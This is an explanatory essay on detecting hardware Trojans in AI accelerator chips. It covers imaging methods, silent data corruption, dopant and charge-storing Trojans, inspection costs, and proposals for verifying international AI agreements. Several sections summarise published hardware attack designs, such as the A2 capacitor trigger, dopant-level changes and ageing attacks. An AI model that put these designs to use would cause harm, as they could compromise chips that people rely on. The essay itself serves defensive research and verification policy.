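Huang proposes to close this gap with the scan chains that factories use to find defects. A tester loads a pattern of bits into the chain of registers, runs the logic for one clock cycle and reads out the result. Scanning alone is a poor defence, because a Trojan can detect the scan and use a copy of the logic it replaced to give the correct result. But that copy takes up space, and if the test is demanding enough, a circuit that can fake the results will be too large for the infrared camera to miss. Nobody has proved how large that circuit must be. Users also rarely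 get access to scan chains, since chip companies keep the test patterns secret and often disable the chains after the factory test.

Better optics help somewhat. In April 2026, Huang published in bunniestudios' *Archive for the 'IRIS' Category* (2026) pictures of his Baochip-1x taken with a commercial laser microscope, a Hamamatsu iPhemos-MP. They are clearer than a home-built setup can produce, but the individual memory cells are still too small to see.

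Another approach is to identify gates by their infrared colour instead of their shape. The metal wires inside a gate act like small antennas, so each type of gate reflects some infrared wavelengths more strongly than others. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging*, simulated this for six types of gate from a 45-nanometre library. Five measurements at different wavelengths and polarisations distinguished the gates with nearly 90 percent accuracy. Because the method needs only one pixel per gate, they estimated that scanning a square centimetre would take two or three minutes, compared with several hours to tens of days for a detailed optical image.

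At 90 percent accuracy, the software would mislabel 100,000 gates in a million, far too many to recover a circuit. These errors may matter less when comparing a chip with one that inspectors photographed in the same way before dissecting it. The owner then only needs to know whether the same spot reflects the same colors on both chips, so a gate type that the software always mislabels would cause no alarm. The simulation doesn't show how much the colors vary between unaltered chips, so somebody would have to measure that first.

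All infrared methods need the back of the chip to be exposed. Many phone chips and processors come in packages that leave the silicon bare, but a chip in ordinary black plastic can't be photographed this way. The surface should also have a mirror polish, which factories provide only on request. An exposed back also conflicts with some protections against physical attack, such as a mesh or an epoxy coating over the chip. Someone who inspects their own chip can add the coating afterwards, but someone who relies on a distant inspector can't easily verify what is underneath it.

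### What X-rays can see

X-rays can reveal wiring in the upper layers that infrared can't show. The most detailed method, **ptychography**, needs a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that accelerates electrons to produce an intense and very orderly X-ray beam. The beam illuminates one small spot of the chip after another, each overlapping the last, and the metal scatters the rays into a pattern on a detector. Because the spots overlap, every part of the chip contributes to several patterns, and a program works out a structure that fits them all.

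In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team began with an Intel processor that cost about $50. They cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide because their X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometres. They later imaged a chip without cutting it up by tilting it, so that the beam took a short path through it, and rotating it in that position, a method called laminography. As a test, they changed a small detail in the design file and compared the altered file with the X-ray image. The mismatch was obvious.

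| Method | Resolution | Area and time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's infrared machine | About 1 µm | Seconds per mm² | Exposed, preferably polished back |
| X-ray laminography, coarse | 500 nm | A square 0.3 mm wide in 30 hours | Bare chip with thinned silicon |
| X-ray laminography, fine | 19 nm | A patch 40 µm wide in 60 hours | Bare chip with thinned silicon |
| Tabletop X-ray tomography (NIST, 2026) | 75–80 nm | About 25 by 10 µm in 10 hours | Chip thinned to about 12 µm, some layers removed |

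At the rates in the table, a one-square-centimetre chip would take nearly four years to scan coarsely and more than 400 years to scan finely. In 2024, the team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nanometres by combining many short exposures to remove the blur from a wobbling beam. That image took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour. If the fine scans in the table also became forty times faster, a square centimetre would still take more than ten years.

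Levi was more optimistic, saying in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that with a few upgrades there was "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering of chips as a service. A year later, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which Levi and Aeppli co-wrote, said that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". The later statement fits the numbers better for now. For an owner, X-rays are most useful for a close look at a few spots that another test has flagged.

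X-ray laminography, though described as non-destructive, can still alter the chip. *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* reports that the researchers polished the silicon down to 20 micrometres for the first laminography images. Too much X-ray exposure can also deform the chip, which is a problem if the owner plans to use it afterwards.

Smaller equipment is improving quickly. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) generated X-rays inside a modified electron microscope at NIST by aiming its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample. With a new detector, they imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, down from about 240, and estimated that they could have achieved similar quality in under two hours. At that rate, a square millimetre would take about 11 months. They had removed all but six of the circuit's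 layers, so this chip could not be put back into use either.

*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) made laminography up to 9.57 times faster overall by processing the data with a neural network constrained by the physics of X-ray scattering. Like the diffusion model for microscope pictures, such a network could smooth away a real change.

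### Chips that are wrong by accident

Operators of large data centres have found that some of their processors compute wrong answers even when no one has attacked them. Engineers call this **silent data corruption** because the machine doesn't crash or log an error. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes it to passing disturbances, subtle manufacturing defects, and design bugs that testing missed. Meta, Google and Alibaba have all reported it in their processors and AI accelerators despite extensive checks.

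Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that at least ten times as many defective chips get through factory tests as the industry aims for, across all types of computing chip in data centres. If the target were one bad chip in 10,000, a fleet of 100,000 would contain at least 100 bad ones instead of 10. This is discouraging for the use of factory tests to find Trojans, which are deliberately hidden, since the tests miss so many accidental defects.

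Operators can look for bad chips by taking machines out of service to run test programs, or by checking calculations as they happen. The simplest check is to repeat a calculation on another machine, but that doubles the cost. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI, allows a much cheaper one. Take this example:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
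| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Adding up the columns of the first matrix gives 4 and 6. Multiplying that row by the second matrix gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column totals of the product: 19 + 43 = 62, and 22 + 50 = 72. If a faulty chip computes 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73, which reveals the error. The same check on the rows gives 94 instead of 93 for the second row. The wrong number must be where that row and column meet, and it is 1 too large, so the software can correct it. For matrices with thousands of rows, the extra work is a tiny fraction of the total.

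For other calculations, *ITHICA* (2026) proposes checking instructions within the running program thread. Mitra and colleagues call for better detection in the field and for ways to quickly trace a wrong result to the defective chip, since engineers still don't know why so many defective chips get through testing.

These checks would also catch some Trojans. The column check would catch a payload that corrupts a matrix product, unless the attacker had planned for the check and altered the totals to match. Repeating a calculation on a second chip would expose a Trojan that is in only one of the two chips, provided its trigger fires during the comparison and changes the answer. This could reveal a single swapped chip, which sampling almost always misses. It would not reveal a Trojan in the masks, because both chips would give the same wrong answer. Neither check would detect a payload that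 only leaks data.

When a chip gives a wrong answer, a defect is the more likely explanation. To check, the owner can run the same inputs on several other chips from the lot. If only one chip fails, it probably has a defect, though it could also be a substitute. If they all fail in the same way, the cause is in the design or the masks, and the next step is to examine one of them under a microscope.

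## Where the method fails: hidden physical changes and very large chips

The proofs described so far treat every wire as a 0 or a 1, and the photographs record shapes. A transistor's behavior also depends on what its silicon contains, on voltages between those that represent 0 and 1, and on how worn it is. A foundry can alter any of these while leaving the netlist and nearly all the shapes unchanged. Size is a separate problem, because the circuits in the Bochum experiment were hundreds of times smaller than an AI accelerator.

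### Transistors with the wrong doping

Doping adds impurities that make a region of silicon n-type or p-type. The wrong impurities in a few regions can leave a transistor permanently on or off, even though every wire and via matches the layout. Becker (2013) described how a malicious factory could use this attack to alter a chip below the transistor level without adding gates or area.

If the foundry altered the a22oi cell that computes F so that its output stayed at 1, a photograph would still show the vias of an a22oi, and the recovery software would record the function F. As with look-alike cells, the equivalence proof would then hold for the recorded function but not for the chip.

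Seven of the sixteen possible tests would expose that change, because it is always on. Becker chose better targets, including a random number generator. An altered generator can produce keys that the attacker can guess, while its output still passes statistical tests.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied a year later in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They removed the layers of a test chip down to the contacts, the metal plugs that touch the transistors. Under an electron microscope, all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon looked different from one another. However, this layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer.

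Their result shows that an analyst can see the change, but it isn't a detection rate over millions of cells. Dorschel and colleagues exclude doping changes from their study, partly because of the cost of such images. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* excludes both doping changes and analog Trojans. Published detection rates for hardware Trojans therefore often don't cover doping changes.

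### A trigger that stores charge

Doping changes affect only existing transistors, so it is hard to build a sophisticated trigger from them. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) combines a hidden trigger with a very small circuit. A digital counter can need hundreds of gates, but the *A2* counter needs as few as one gate because it counts with electric charge.

The trigger uses a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches and leaks charge between switches. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but an attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor is full. The circuit then changes the bit that records whether the current program has full control of the processor.

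The researchers had a processor with this Trojan manufactured, and the attack worked. Five ordinary programs, each run at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, never triggered the Trojan. The processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts, while the trigger drew at most half a microwatt in simulation. Power readings varied by up to 3 microwatts anyway, so a tester would have little chance of noticing the trigger's draw.

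A model checker would not find the trigger either, because a digital model has no state for a partly charged capacitor. An attack doesn't have to follow digital rules, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

Yang and colleagues also thought visual inspection was unlikely to find the added gate, because it looks almost identical to all the others. That seems too pessimistic if the inspector has the layout. The gate sits where the layout shows empty space or filler, and the Bochum team found all 16 added cells in its experiment. An inspector who has only a netlist is more likely to miss the Trojan, because the recovery software may assign an ordinary logic function to the gate.

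An outside firm that draws the layout could also add the trigger before the file goes to the foundry. The chip and the layout would then match, and only an independent comparison of the layout with the netlist would reveal the extra parts. *SPICED* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to find such triggers in the netlists of analog circuits. The tool works before fabrication, so it can't detect a change the foundry makes.

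### Guard wires, sensors and split factories

Designers can also make the trigger hard to connect. Trippel, Shin and colleagues do this in *T-TER* (2019) by surrounding the wires an attacker would want with guard wires, which leave no free surface for a connection. They tested this on 45-nanometre layouts of an open-source system, protecting a processor's privilege bit, a completion signal and the bits of an encryption key. The guard wires covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires, and power and delay each rose by less than 1 percent. An earlier defence, which fills empty space with extra cells, still left room for the charge-storing Trojan when 95 percent of the space was filled.

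An attacker could try to remove a guard wire, move it or bend it out of the way. A missing wire fails a simple continuity test, and a moved one interferes differently with its neighbours. A bend is harder to detect. The smallest useful one lengthens the wire by 0.28 micrometres, which delays a signal by

0.28 µm × √3.9 ÷ (speed of light) ≈ 1.8 femtoseconds

where 3.9 describes the insulation around the wire. The best laboratory equipment is accurate to about 2.6 femtoseconds, so one measurement isn't enough. Trippel and colleagues calculated that 14 measurements would detect the bend with 95 percent confidence, and 24 with 99 percent.

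This defence is attractive because testers can measure the guard wires on every chip that goes into service. But the evidence comes from layouts and simulations, not manufactured chips. Designers also have to decide in advance which wires need protection, and the researchers don't recommend the method if every wire needs it. Guard wires don't protect against a doping change, because it needs no new connection.

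Another defence, R2D2, puts sensors on the chip that raise an alarm if a sensitive signal switches suspiciously often. Trippel and colleagues object that a foundry could disable the sensors while adding the Trojan, and the owner would have no way to tell. They are promoting a rival method, but the objection is sound unless somebody also inspects the sensors.

In *split manufacturing*, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds some of the wires. Yang and colleagues doubt that this would stop their attack, because the untrusted foundry would still make the register that the attack targets. They also cite researchers who recovered up to 96 percent of the missing wires by reasoning about how layout software works. Splitting the chip at the lowest metal layer might stop the attack, but the two foundries would have to align a huge number of tiny connections, and nobody had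 shown a working chip made that way.

### Chips that wear out early

A foundry can damage a chip without changing what it computes. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) calls such physical changes *parametric* Trojans. For example, altering the dose of doping or the thickness of insulation can make transistors slow down or fail early.

Transistors age in normal use. In one common process, p-type transistors that stay on for long periods gradually need a higher voltage to switch, so the circuit slows down. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) reviews proposals for accelerating this process. Some are intended to make the chip fail just after its warranty ends, and one uses ageing as the trigger for another malicious circuit.

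An equivalence proof doesn't cover delay or aging. Engineers check timing before manufacture, but they calculate it from the foundry's transistor models. A photograph from above doesn't show a slightly thinner layer of insulation, and a chip with this change passes its factory tests when new.

Yang and colleagues say that a defender would have to dissect and measure many chips to tell whether the foundry had altered its process. But this attack weakens the whole chip, and weakens some chips more than others, so the attacker can't choose when a particular chip fails.

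For the owner, this is mostly a reliability problem, and chip companies already have a test for it. They run sample chips at high temperature and raised voltage, often for about 1,000 hours, to simulate years of use. If 59 randomly chosen chips survive, the owner can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the lot would have failed the same test. The test covers only wear that heat and voltage accelerate, so it could miss a change triggered by one unusual workload.

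Ageing can also help inspectors. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that combines ageing with a change in supply voltage. The circuit briefly becomes slow enough to make mistakes, and the pattern of wrong output bits serves as a fingerprint. Extra gates change the delays and therefore the pattern. Researchers have studied the method for 45- and 14-nanometre processes, but as described it relies on simulated delays. On real chips, a tester would again have to separate a Trojan's effect from ordinary manufacturing variation.

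### A laser through the back

*LAT-UP* (2023), by Parvin, Goli and colleagues, proposes a method that could reveal doping changes, altered transistor sizes and stored-charge triggers without destroying the chip. An inspector scans a laser across the back of the chip while slightly varying the chip's supply voltage. The amount of infrared light that returns depends on the electric charge in each transistor. The inspector compares the resulting image with one calculated from the layout, so no known-good chip is needed.

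In simulation, a gate with altered doping looked clearly different from a normal one, and the charge-storing trigger appeared as an extra pattern. Lengthening a transistor from 28 to 32 nanometres changed the image only slightly, and the researchers expect this change to be harder to detect on a real device. They had to assume how strongly a wrongly doped transistor reflects light, so the doping result needs to be tested on real silicon.

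The smallest detail such a microscope can separate is

0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For light of 1,300 nanometres, a good lens in air (0.75) gives 867 nanometres. A lens pressed against the silicon (3.5) gives 186, which is roughly the height of a whole logic gate on the most advanced processes. Parvin and colleagues cite work that analysed single transistors down to 10-nanometre processes with such lenses, but that is easier when the analyst already knows where to look.

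### Three years for one layer

The chips in AI data centres are close to the largest that a foundry can print in one piece, about 800 square millimetres. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of their 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need

36 hours ÷ 0.962 × 800 ≈ 29,900 hours ≈ 3.4 years

to photograph one layer of an AI chip. The pictures would also be too coarse, since they were already noisy at 28 nanometres and current AI chips have much smaller features. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels, and the time would rise to almost 14 years.

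Puschner and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as scalable to large chips. They are right about the computing. Their software took four hours on the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, 800 square millimetres would take about 3,300 hours, which a hundred laptops could finish in a day and a half.

Parallel microscopes now remove most of the delay in photography too. ZEISS sells an electron microscope that scans with 91 beams at once, and says it covers a square centimetre in about three hours, with pixels 3.5 nanometres wide. At that rate, scanning 800 square millimetres takes about a day and produces about 70 terabytes of data.

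Sustained speeds may be lower. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), such machines reach 3.6 billion pixels a second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million after counting downtime and sample changes. Brain researchers photograph thousands of thin slices, whereas an inspector can leave one chip in the machine for days, so the speed for chips probably lies between the two estimates.

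| Method | Basis | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Bochum microscope | 36 hours for 0.962 mm² | 3.4 years per layer |
| The same, with pixels half as wide | Four times as many pixels | 14 years per layer |
| 91 beams, maker's figure | 3 hours per cm² | 1 day per layer |
| 91 beams, sustained speed in brain research | 100–200 million pixels a second | 4–8 days per layer |
| X-rays at 4 nm resolution | 40 hours for a sample under 5 µm wide | More than 180,000 years, all layers |

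Fifteen metal layers would take two weeks to four months on one such machine, or somewhat less if the analyst photographs the coarser upper layers with larger pixels. A doping check that needs 16 times as many pictures as one metal layer would take 16 days at the maker's speed, if the machine can show doping at all.

X-ray imaging of a whole chip at this resolution remains impractical, even with a faster synchrotron. The sample in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. Parallel beams can help here as well. *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV* (2024) reports a resolution of 35 nanometres with several beams and 34 with one. But it scanned an area of only 95 by 125 micrometres, and 800 square millimetres is more than 67,000 times larger.

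With a fast electron microscope, preparing the chip and reviewing the results become the slow steps. An analyst has to polish away each layer evenly across a surface several hundred times larger than those in Bochum. False alarms also increase with area. The original software raised 360 on the 28-nanometre chip, which corresponds to about 300,000 on 800 square millimetres. At half a minute each, reviewing them would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The newer method based on via positions would reduce this to about 90,000 false alarms, or about 19 working weeks of review, if it were used only for replaced cells. An AI vision model could do the first sorting, as long as the analysts plant secret changes to measure how many it misses.

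At the density of the Bochum chip, about eight million cells could also be swapped invisibly, unless the designers had excluded look-alike cells. Current chips are even denser. The Paul Scherrer Institute says advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or 80 billion on a chip of this size.

Sampling is still slow and expensive, even with faster photography. Detecting an alteration in 1 percent of a large lot requires destroying 299 chips. At one day per chip, a single machine would need ten months to photograph one layer of each. If each accelerator costs $30,000, the chips alone would cost about $9 million.

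### An AI accelerator, part by part

An accelerator contains much more than one large chip, and each part allows different checks. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, joins two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of nearly the maximum size and surrounds them with eight stacks of memory.

| Part | What engineers can specify | What they can prove | What images show | What tests show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
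| Compute arrays | Exact arithmetic | That one unit computes correctly | Differences from the layout or from neighbouring units | Wrong matrix products |
| Memory stacks | Commands and timing | That the controller obeys the rules | Irregularities in repeated cells | Wrong or lost data |
| Analog links | Voltages, timing and error rates | Properties of the digital parts | Shapes, but not exact electrical behavior | Signal quality and errors |
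| Back-side power | Permitted voltage drops | Connections; simulation covers the rest | Wide wires, easily | Voltage under load |
| Chiplet connections | Protocols and a wiring list | Properties of the protocol | Bumps and coarse wires, with X-rays | Broken or swapped connections |
| Firmware | Permitted behavior | Properties of small, critical programs | Some permanently stored code | Whether a copy matches the approved file |
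| Fuses and keys | Rules for their use | That keys don't reach forbidden outputs | Some fuses, on the destroyed sample | Settings and possession of a key |

The compute arrays, which do most of the arithmetic, are large but are the easiest part to check because they repeat the same unit many times. Engineers can prove one unit correct with algebra and then check that the others are copies. Inspectors can also compare photographs of neighbouring units, and column totals will expose many wrong products while the chip is in use. The scheduling logic around the arrays is much less regular. It decides which data go where, so it is a better place to hide a trigger, and current solvers may not be able to complete a proof about it.

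The eight **memory stacks** contain twelve memory dies each. These 96 dies, at roughly 100 square millimetres apiece, have about six times the area of the two compute dies. Public standards define the memory's commands, but the makers keep their layouts secret. An inspector without a layout can still look for cells that differ from their neighbours. That doesn't work for the base die, the chip at the bottom of each stack that connects it to the accelerator, because it contains ordinary logic. All the stack's data pass through the base die, but the accelerator could encrypt them before storing them, which would keep them secret even if the stack contained a Trojan.

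The **analog links** carry data to other accelerators at such high speeds that engineers have to describe the signals as continuous voltages. Engineers simulate these circuits under many conditions, but a simulation covers only the conditions they choose. A link could work correctly and still leak information through tiny timing variations within its permitted tolerance. Encrypting data before it enters the link protects the data, but a Trojan could still disable the link.

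**Back-side power** makes chips faster by putting the wires that supply electricity on the opposite side of the transistors from the signal wires. Intel began volume production with this arrangement in 2025, using its 18A process, and TSMC scheduled its own version, A16, for the second half of 2026. Blackwell Ultra still uses the older arrangement. The new power wires are wide and easy to photograph, but they cover the silicon that inspectors have been looking through. This rules out the most convenient ways of inspecting a chip, which are imaging it with infrared cameras, probing it with lasers, and etching away bare silicon to reach the cells from behind.

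**Chiplets** are small dies that manufacturers combine in one package, sometimes from several foundries. Each needs its own reference and its own sample, and someone at the packaging plant could swap in a different die. According to Fonseca and colleagues, commercial X-ray machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is enough to see the solder bumps between dies, many of which are tens of micrometres wide. They also say the industry lacks great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories, so the wiring inside each die is still too fine to check this way.

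**Firmware**, the software that starts and controls the accelerator, is a file, so an owner can compare its hash with that of an approved version. But the owner usually has to rely on the chip's own report of which firmware it is running, and a hardware Trojan could falsify that report. Updates can also change the firmware after the inspection. Some code is stored permanently in read-only memory, where a photograph may show the bits. But in some designs the bits differ only in doping, so an ordinary photograph shows identical cells for 0 and 1.

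**Fuses** are tiny elements that the manufacturer sets once, after the silicon is finished. They can switch off defective compute units, close the debugging port or select which software the chip will accept. Two untampered chips from the same wafer can therefore have different settings, so dissecting one doesn't reveal the settings of the other. The owner can read most settings electronically, but only through circuits on the same chip.

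**Keys** are even harder, because each chip should have its own and nobody should be able to read it. The owner can send the chip a random number and check the signature that comes back. A valid signature shows that something on the other end has access to the key, but the factory could still have kept a copy, and the circuit holding the key might not be the one in the photographs.

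## Whether rival states could rely on such a check for AI chips

A company that checks its own chips only has to convince itself. The check would have to meet a higher standard under proposed international agreements on AI, in which one government would use chips to find out what another government's data centres are computing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. Each country might have to register every model it trains, run only approved models, and not use those models for any purpose on a forbidden list.

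Both governments have to trust the device that collects the evidence. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the same problem with machines that measure warheads. The host has to be confident that the machine leaks no secrets, while the inspector has to be confident that the host hasn't hidden a switch in it that turns a fail into a pass. In an AI data centre, the secrets are models, training data and customers' messages. Each side will also suspect any chip that the other side made.

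Such suspicions already affect ordinary trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Inspection would have been unlikely to settle the matter, because the H20 is about as large as a foundry can print and an outside inspector would have had no layout to compare it with.

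### Hardware that provably obeys its rules

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the most ambitious answer. It defines provably compliant hardware as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One example is an AI chip that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys agreed safety rules. AI would find the proofs, which may be far too long for a person to follow, and a simple program would check them. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code. A government would then have to understand the rules and the checker, but it wouldn't have to trust the AI, the programmer or the rival state.

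They expected AI to transform theorem proving soon, and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 support that prediction. The hardware half of their plan has progressed much less. Their list of unsolved problems includes a mathematical framework for physical devices, sensors that provably detect every form of tampering, and chips designed so that an inspection is guaranteed to reveal dangerous flaws. Their example of such a flaw is the Trojan that stores charge in a capacitor, which a digital model can't represent.

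Critics of the plan object that a proof is about a description of a machine, so even a flawless proof doesn't show that the physical machine matches the description. Tegmark and Omohundro would narrow this gap by treating the device as an approximation of a computation and calculating how large the error can be. Engineers do something similar when they use a model of transistors to justify a simpler model of gates.

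In an attack called Rowhammer, reading the same rows of a memory chip over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which should be impossible according to the chip's logic. Engineers could add this effect to the model and then prove that a program never reads memory in a harmful pattern. But this approach works only for known effects in a chip that the foundry built as designed, because the model wouldn't include a capacitor that the foundry had added.

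Tegmark and Omohundro suggest preventing such additions with provably protected factories and a secure record of where each chip has been since. But the factory's machines also contain chips, so someone has to establish trust in the first ones by other means, and a rival government has to accept the result. The best available assurance is a proof about the design files combined with a measured detection rate for the silicon. The critics are right that this doesn't prove the physical chip matches its design. Whether it is good enough depends on how much a cheat would lose if caught.

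### Putting the guard on the AI chip

A less sweeping proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI accelerator, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor would monitor the accelerator and enforce the rules the parties had agreed on, and its design would be open for anyone to audit. Two rival governments would need formal proofs that the design enforces the rules, and then inspections of randomly chosen chips to show that the silicon matches the design.

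*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing many tiny security blocks throughout an AI chip, each of which stops the circuits around it unless the chip has a valid licence. Designers would put each block's transistors next to the circuits it controls, so anyone who tried to edit a block out would risk ruining the chip.

A block that checks a licence is a good subject for a formal proof, because engineers can state its job precisely and it has few states. The rest of the chip is harder to check, because the proposal calls for an audit of the layout to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several such blocks. One unguarded path would defeat the purpose, so the audit has to cover the whole accelerator. If the foundry is not trusted, inspectors also have to look for such a path in the silicon, across some 800 square millimetres and every metal layer,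 and the small size of the blocks does little to make that easier.

The main opponent in that proposal is a secret private project with a billion dollars, and defending against a hostile state is the more ambitious goal. The difference matters because a state may control the foundry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the more serious threat from a state as a back door planted during design, packaging or fabrication, which spreads through a whole production run. Because the change is in the whole run, inspectors can find it by opening a single chip, provided it is visible in the pictures.

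*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also sets a lower standard, under which the hardware only has to make evasion cost more than compliance for weaker attackers and make evasion by states detectable. The paper compares this task with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on tampering leaving evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of guards on the same chip as the accelerator, predicting that they will have "irreparable design flaws" unless governments make a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of insecure chips. Tightening the guard's security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole accelerator, which chip companies have strong commercial reasons to resist. Separate monitoring hardware avoids this conflict and can use an older, simpler manufacturing process, which makes it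 much easier to inspect.

### Letting each side trust only its own chips

Cankaya goes further and advises researchers to stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. The proposed system uses chips that only one side trusts, has them check one another, and joins them with optical parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. It would work like this:

1. A splitter copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. In its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.
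2. A small device without software, called a network tap, computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the foreign verifier. The data centre's owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
3. The owner keeps the traffic, or keeps what is needed to reproduce it.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer room inside the data centre. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the owner has failed the check.
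5. At least three separate computers rerun the AI computation that the owner claims to have performed. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

The verifier could still use its tap to smuggle out secrets through the brightness or timing of the tap's light pulses. The owner therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at randomised times. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the owner hasn't altered the message.

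Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, which nobody can inspect fully. Cankaya has a small trusted chip send the accelerator the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so a corrupted accelerator can't simply repeat it. The protection seems incomplete, because the owner supplies the inputs and might hide the desired answer in them for a Trojan in the accelerator to find. Using accelerators from different suppliers would make that harder. Their results also have to match bit for bit, which takes care because AI chips often round numbers in different orders.

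The whole design relies on cheats wanting to stay hidden. Cheating is a bad bet if

(chance of detection) × (cost of being caught) > (expected gain)

and random checks can make the chance of detection high. Suppose one computation in 10,000 breaks the rules. Checking 30,000 at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a large data centre performs millions a day. An attacker can rehearse on a secret copy of the system, however, and would presumably try only what had worked there.

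Cankaya's paper treats every chip as untrusted unless the country relying on it made it at home. Even then, each government would still want to know that its own foundry had built what its engineers designed. But it would have the layout, could open as many samples as it liked, and wouldn't have to persuade a rival. Imaging and equivalence checking work best under these conditions.

The plan is a working draft, and some of its components don't exist yet, including a version, built entirely in hard-wired logic, of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The system also needs guards and cameras, and it can only monitor data centres that the verifier knows about.

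### Thirty years of warhead inspection

Cankaya's main evidence against a shared processor comes from nuclear arms control. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask how to show an inspector that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else about it. The usual answer is an *information barrier*, a device that takes secret radiation measurements and displays only a pass or a fail.

Researchers have worked on such barriers since around 1990. Kütt and Glaser compare seven earlier prototypes or families of prototypes, including American systems with Intel 486 processors, one that ran Windows XP, and a British-Norwegian device with an 8-bit microcontroller. A barrier succeeds only if the host allows it near a real warhead and the inspector trusts it, perhaps after taking it apart. Kütt and Glaser conclude that no system had met both conditions.

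Cankaya also quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The linked source, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), is a research article, not a review. The quoted statement is the premise for its proposal to use a physical process, without electronics or software, to scramble the measurement much as a hash would. The article predates the Bochum experiment and recent progress in AI-driven proof, although neither has produced a method that rival states accept.

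Other researchers avoided electronics as well. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles. In the basic scheme, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a genuine warhead produces 300 bubbles in one detector and 700 in another, the host starts them at 700 and 300. Both end at 1,000, so the inspector learns that the object matches but nothing about its shape. A fake would leave uneven totals. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, favor passive detectors partly because an attacker can alter hardware below the level of the transistor.

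Kütt and Glaser kept the electronics but used very old ones. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe with a MOS 6502, the 1970s processor whose circuit hobbyists recovered from photographs. It has about 4,200 transistors and little capacity for hidden software. Its designers could not have planned a back door for an inspection system that didn't exist yet.

The device sorts the gamma rays from an object into twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a trusted warhead:

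χ² = sum over the bands of (measured − expected)² ÷ expected

If the device expects 100 counts in a band and measures 120, that band adds 20² ÷ 100 = 4 to the total. A large total means the objects differ. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the prototype could detect subtle differences between radiation sources.

The argument from age is good but doesn't cover everything. Factories still make the 6502, so someone could substitute a modern imitation. Inspectors would have to open a few samples to rule that out, though an ordinary microscope would be enough. The prototype also needs a chip that turns the detector's voltages into numbers, and a Trojan in that chip could falsify the measurement before the 6502 received it.

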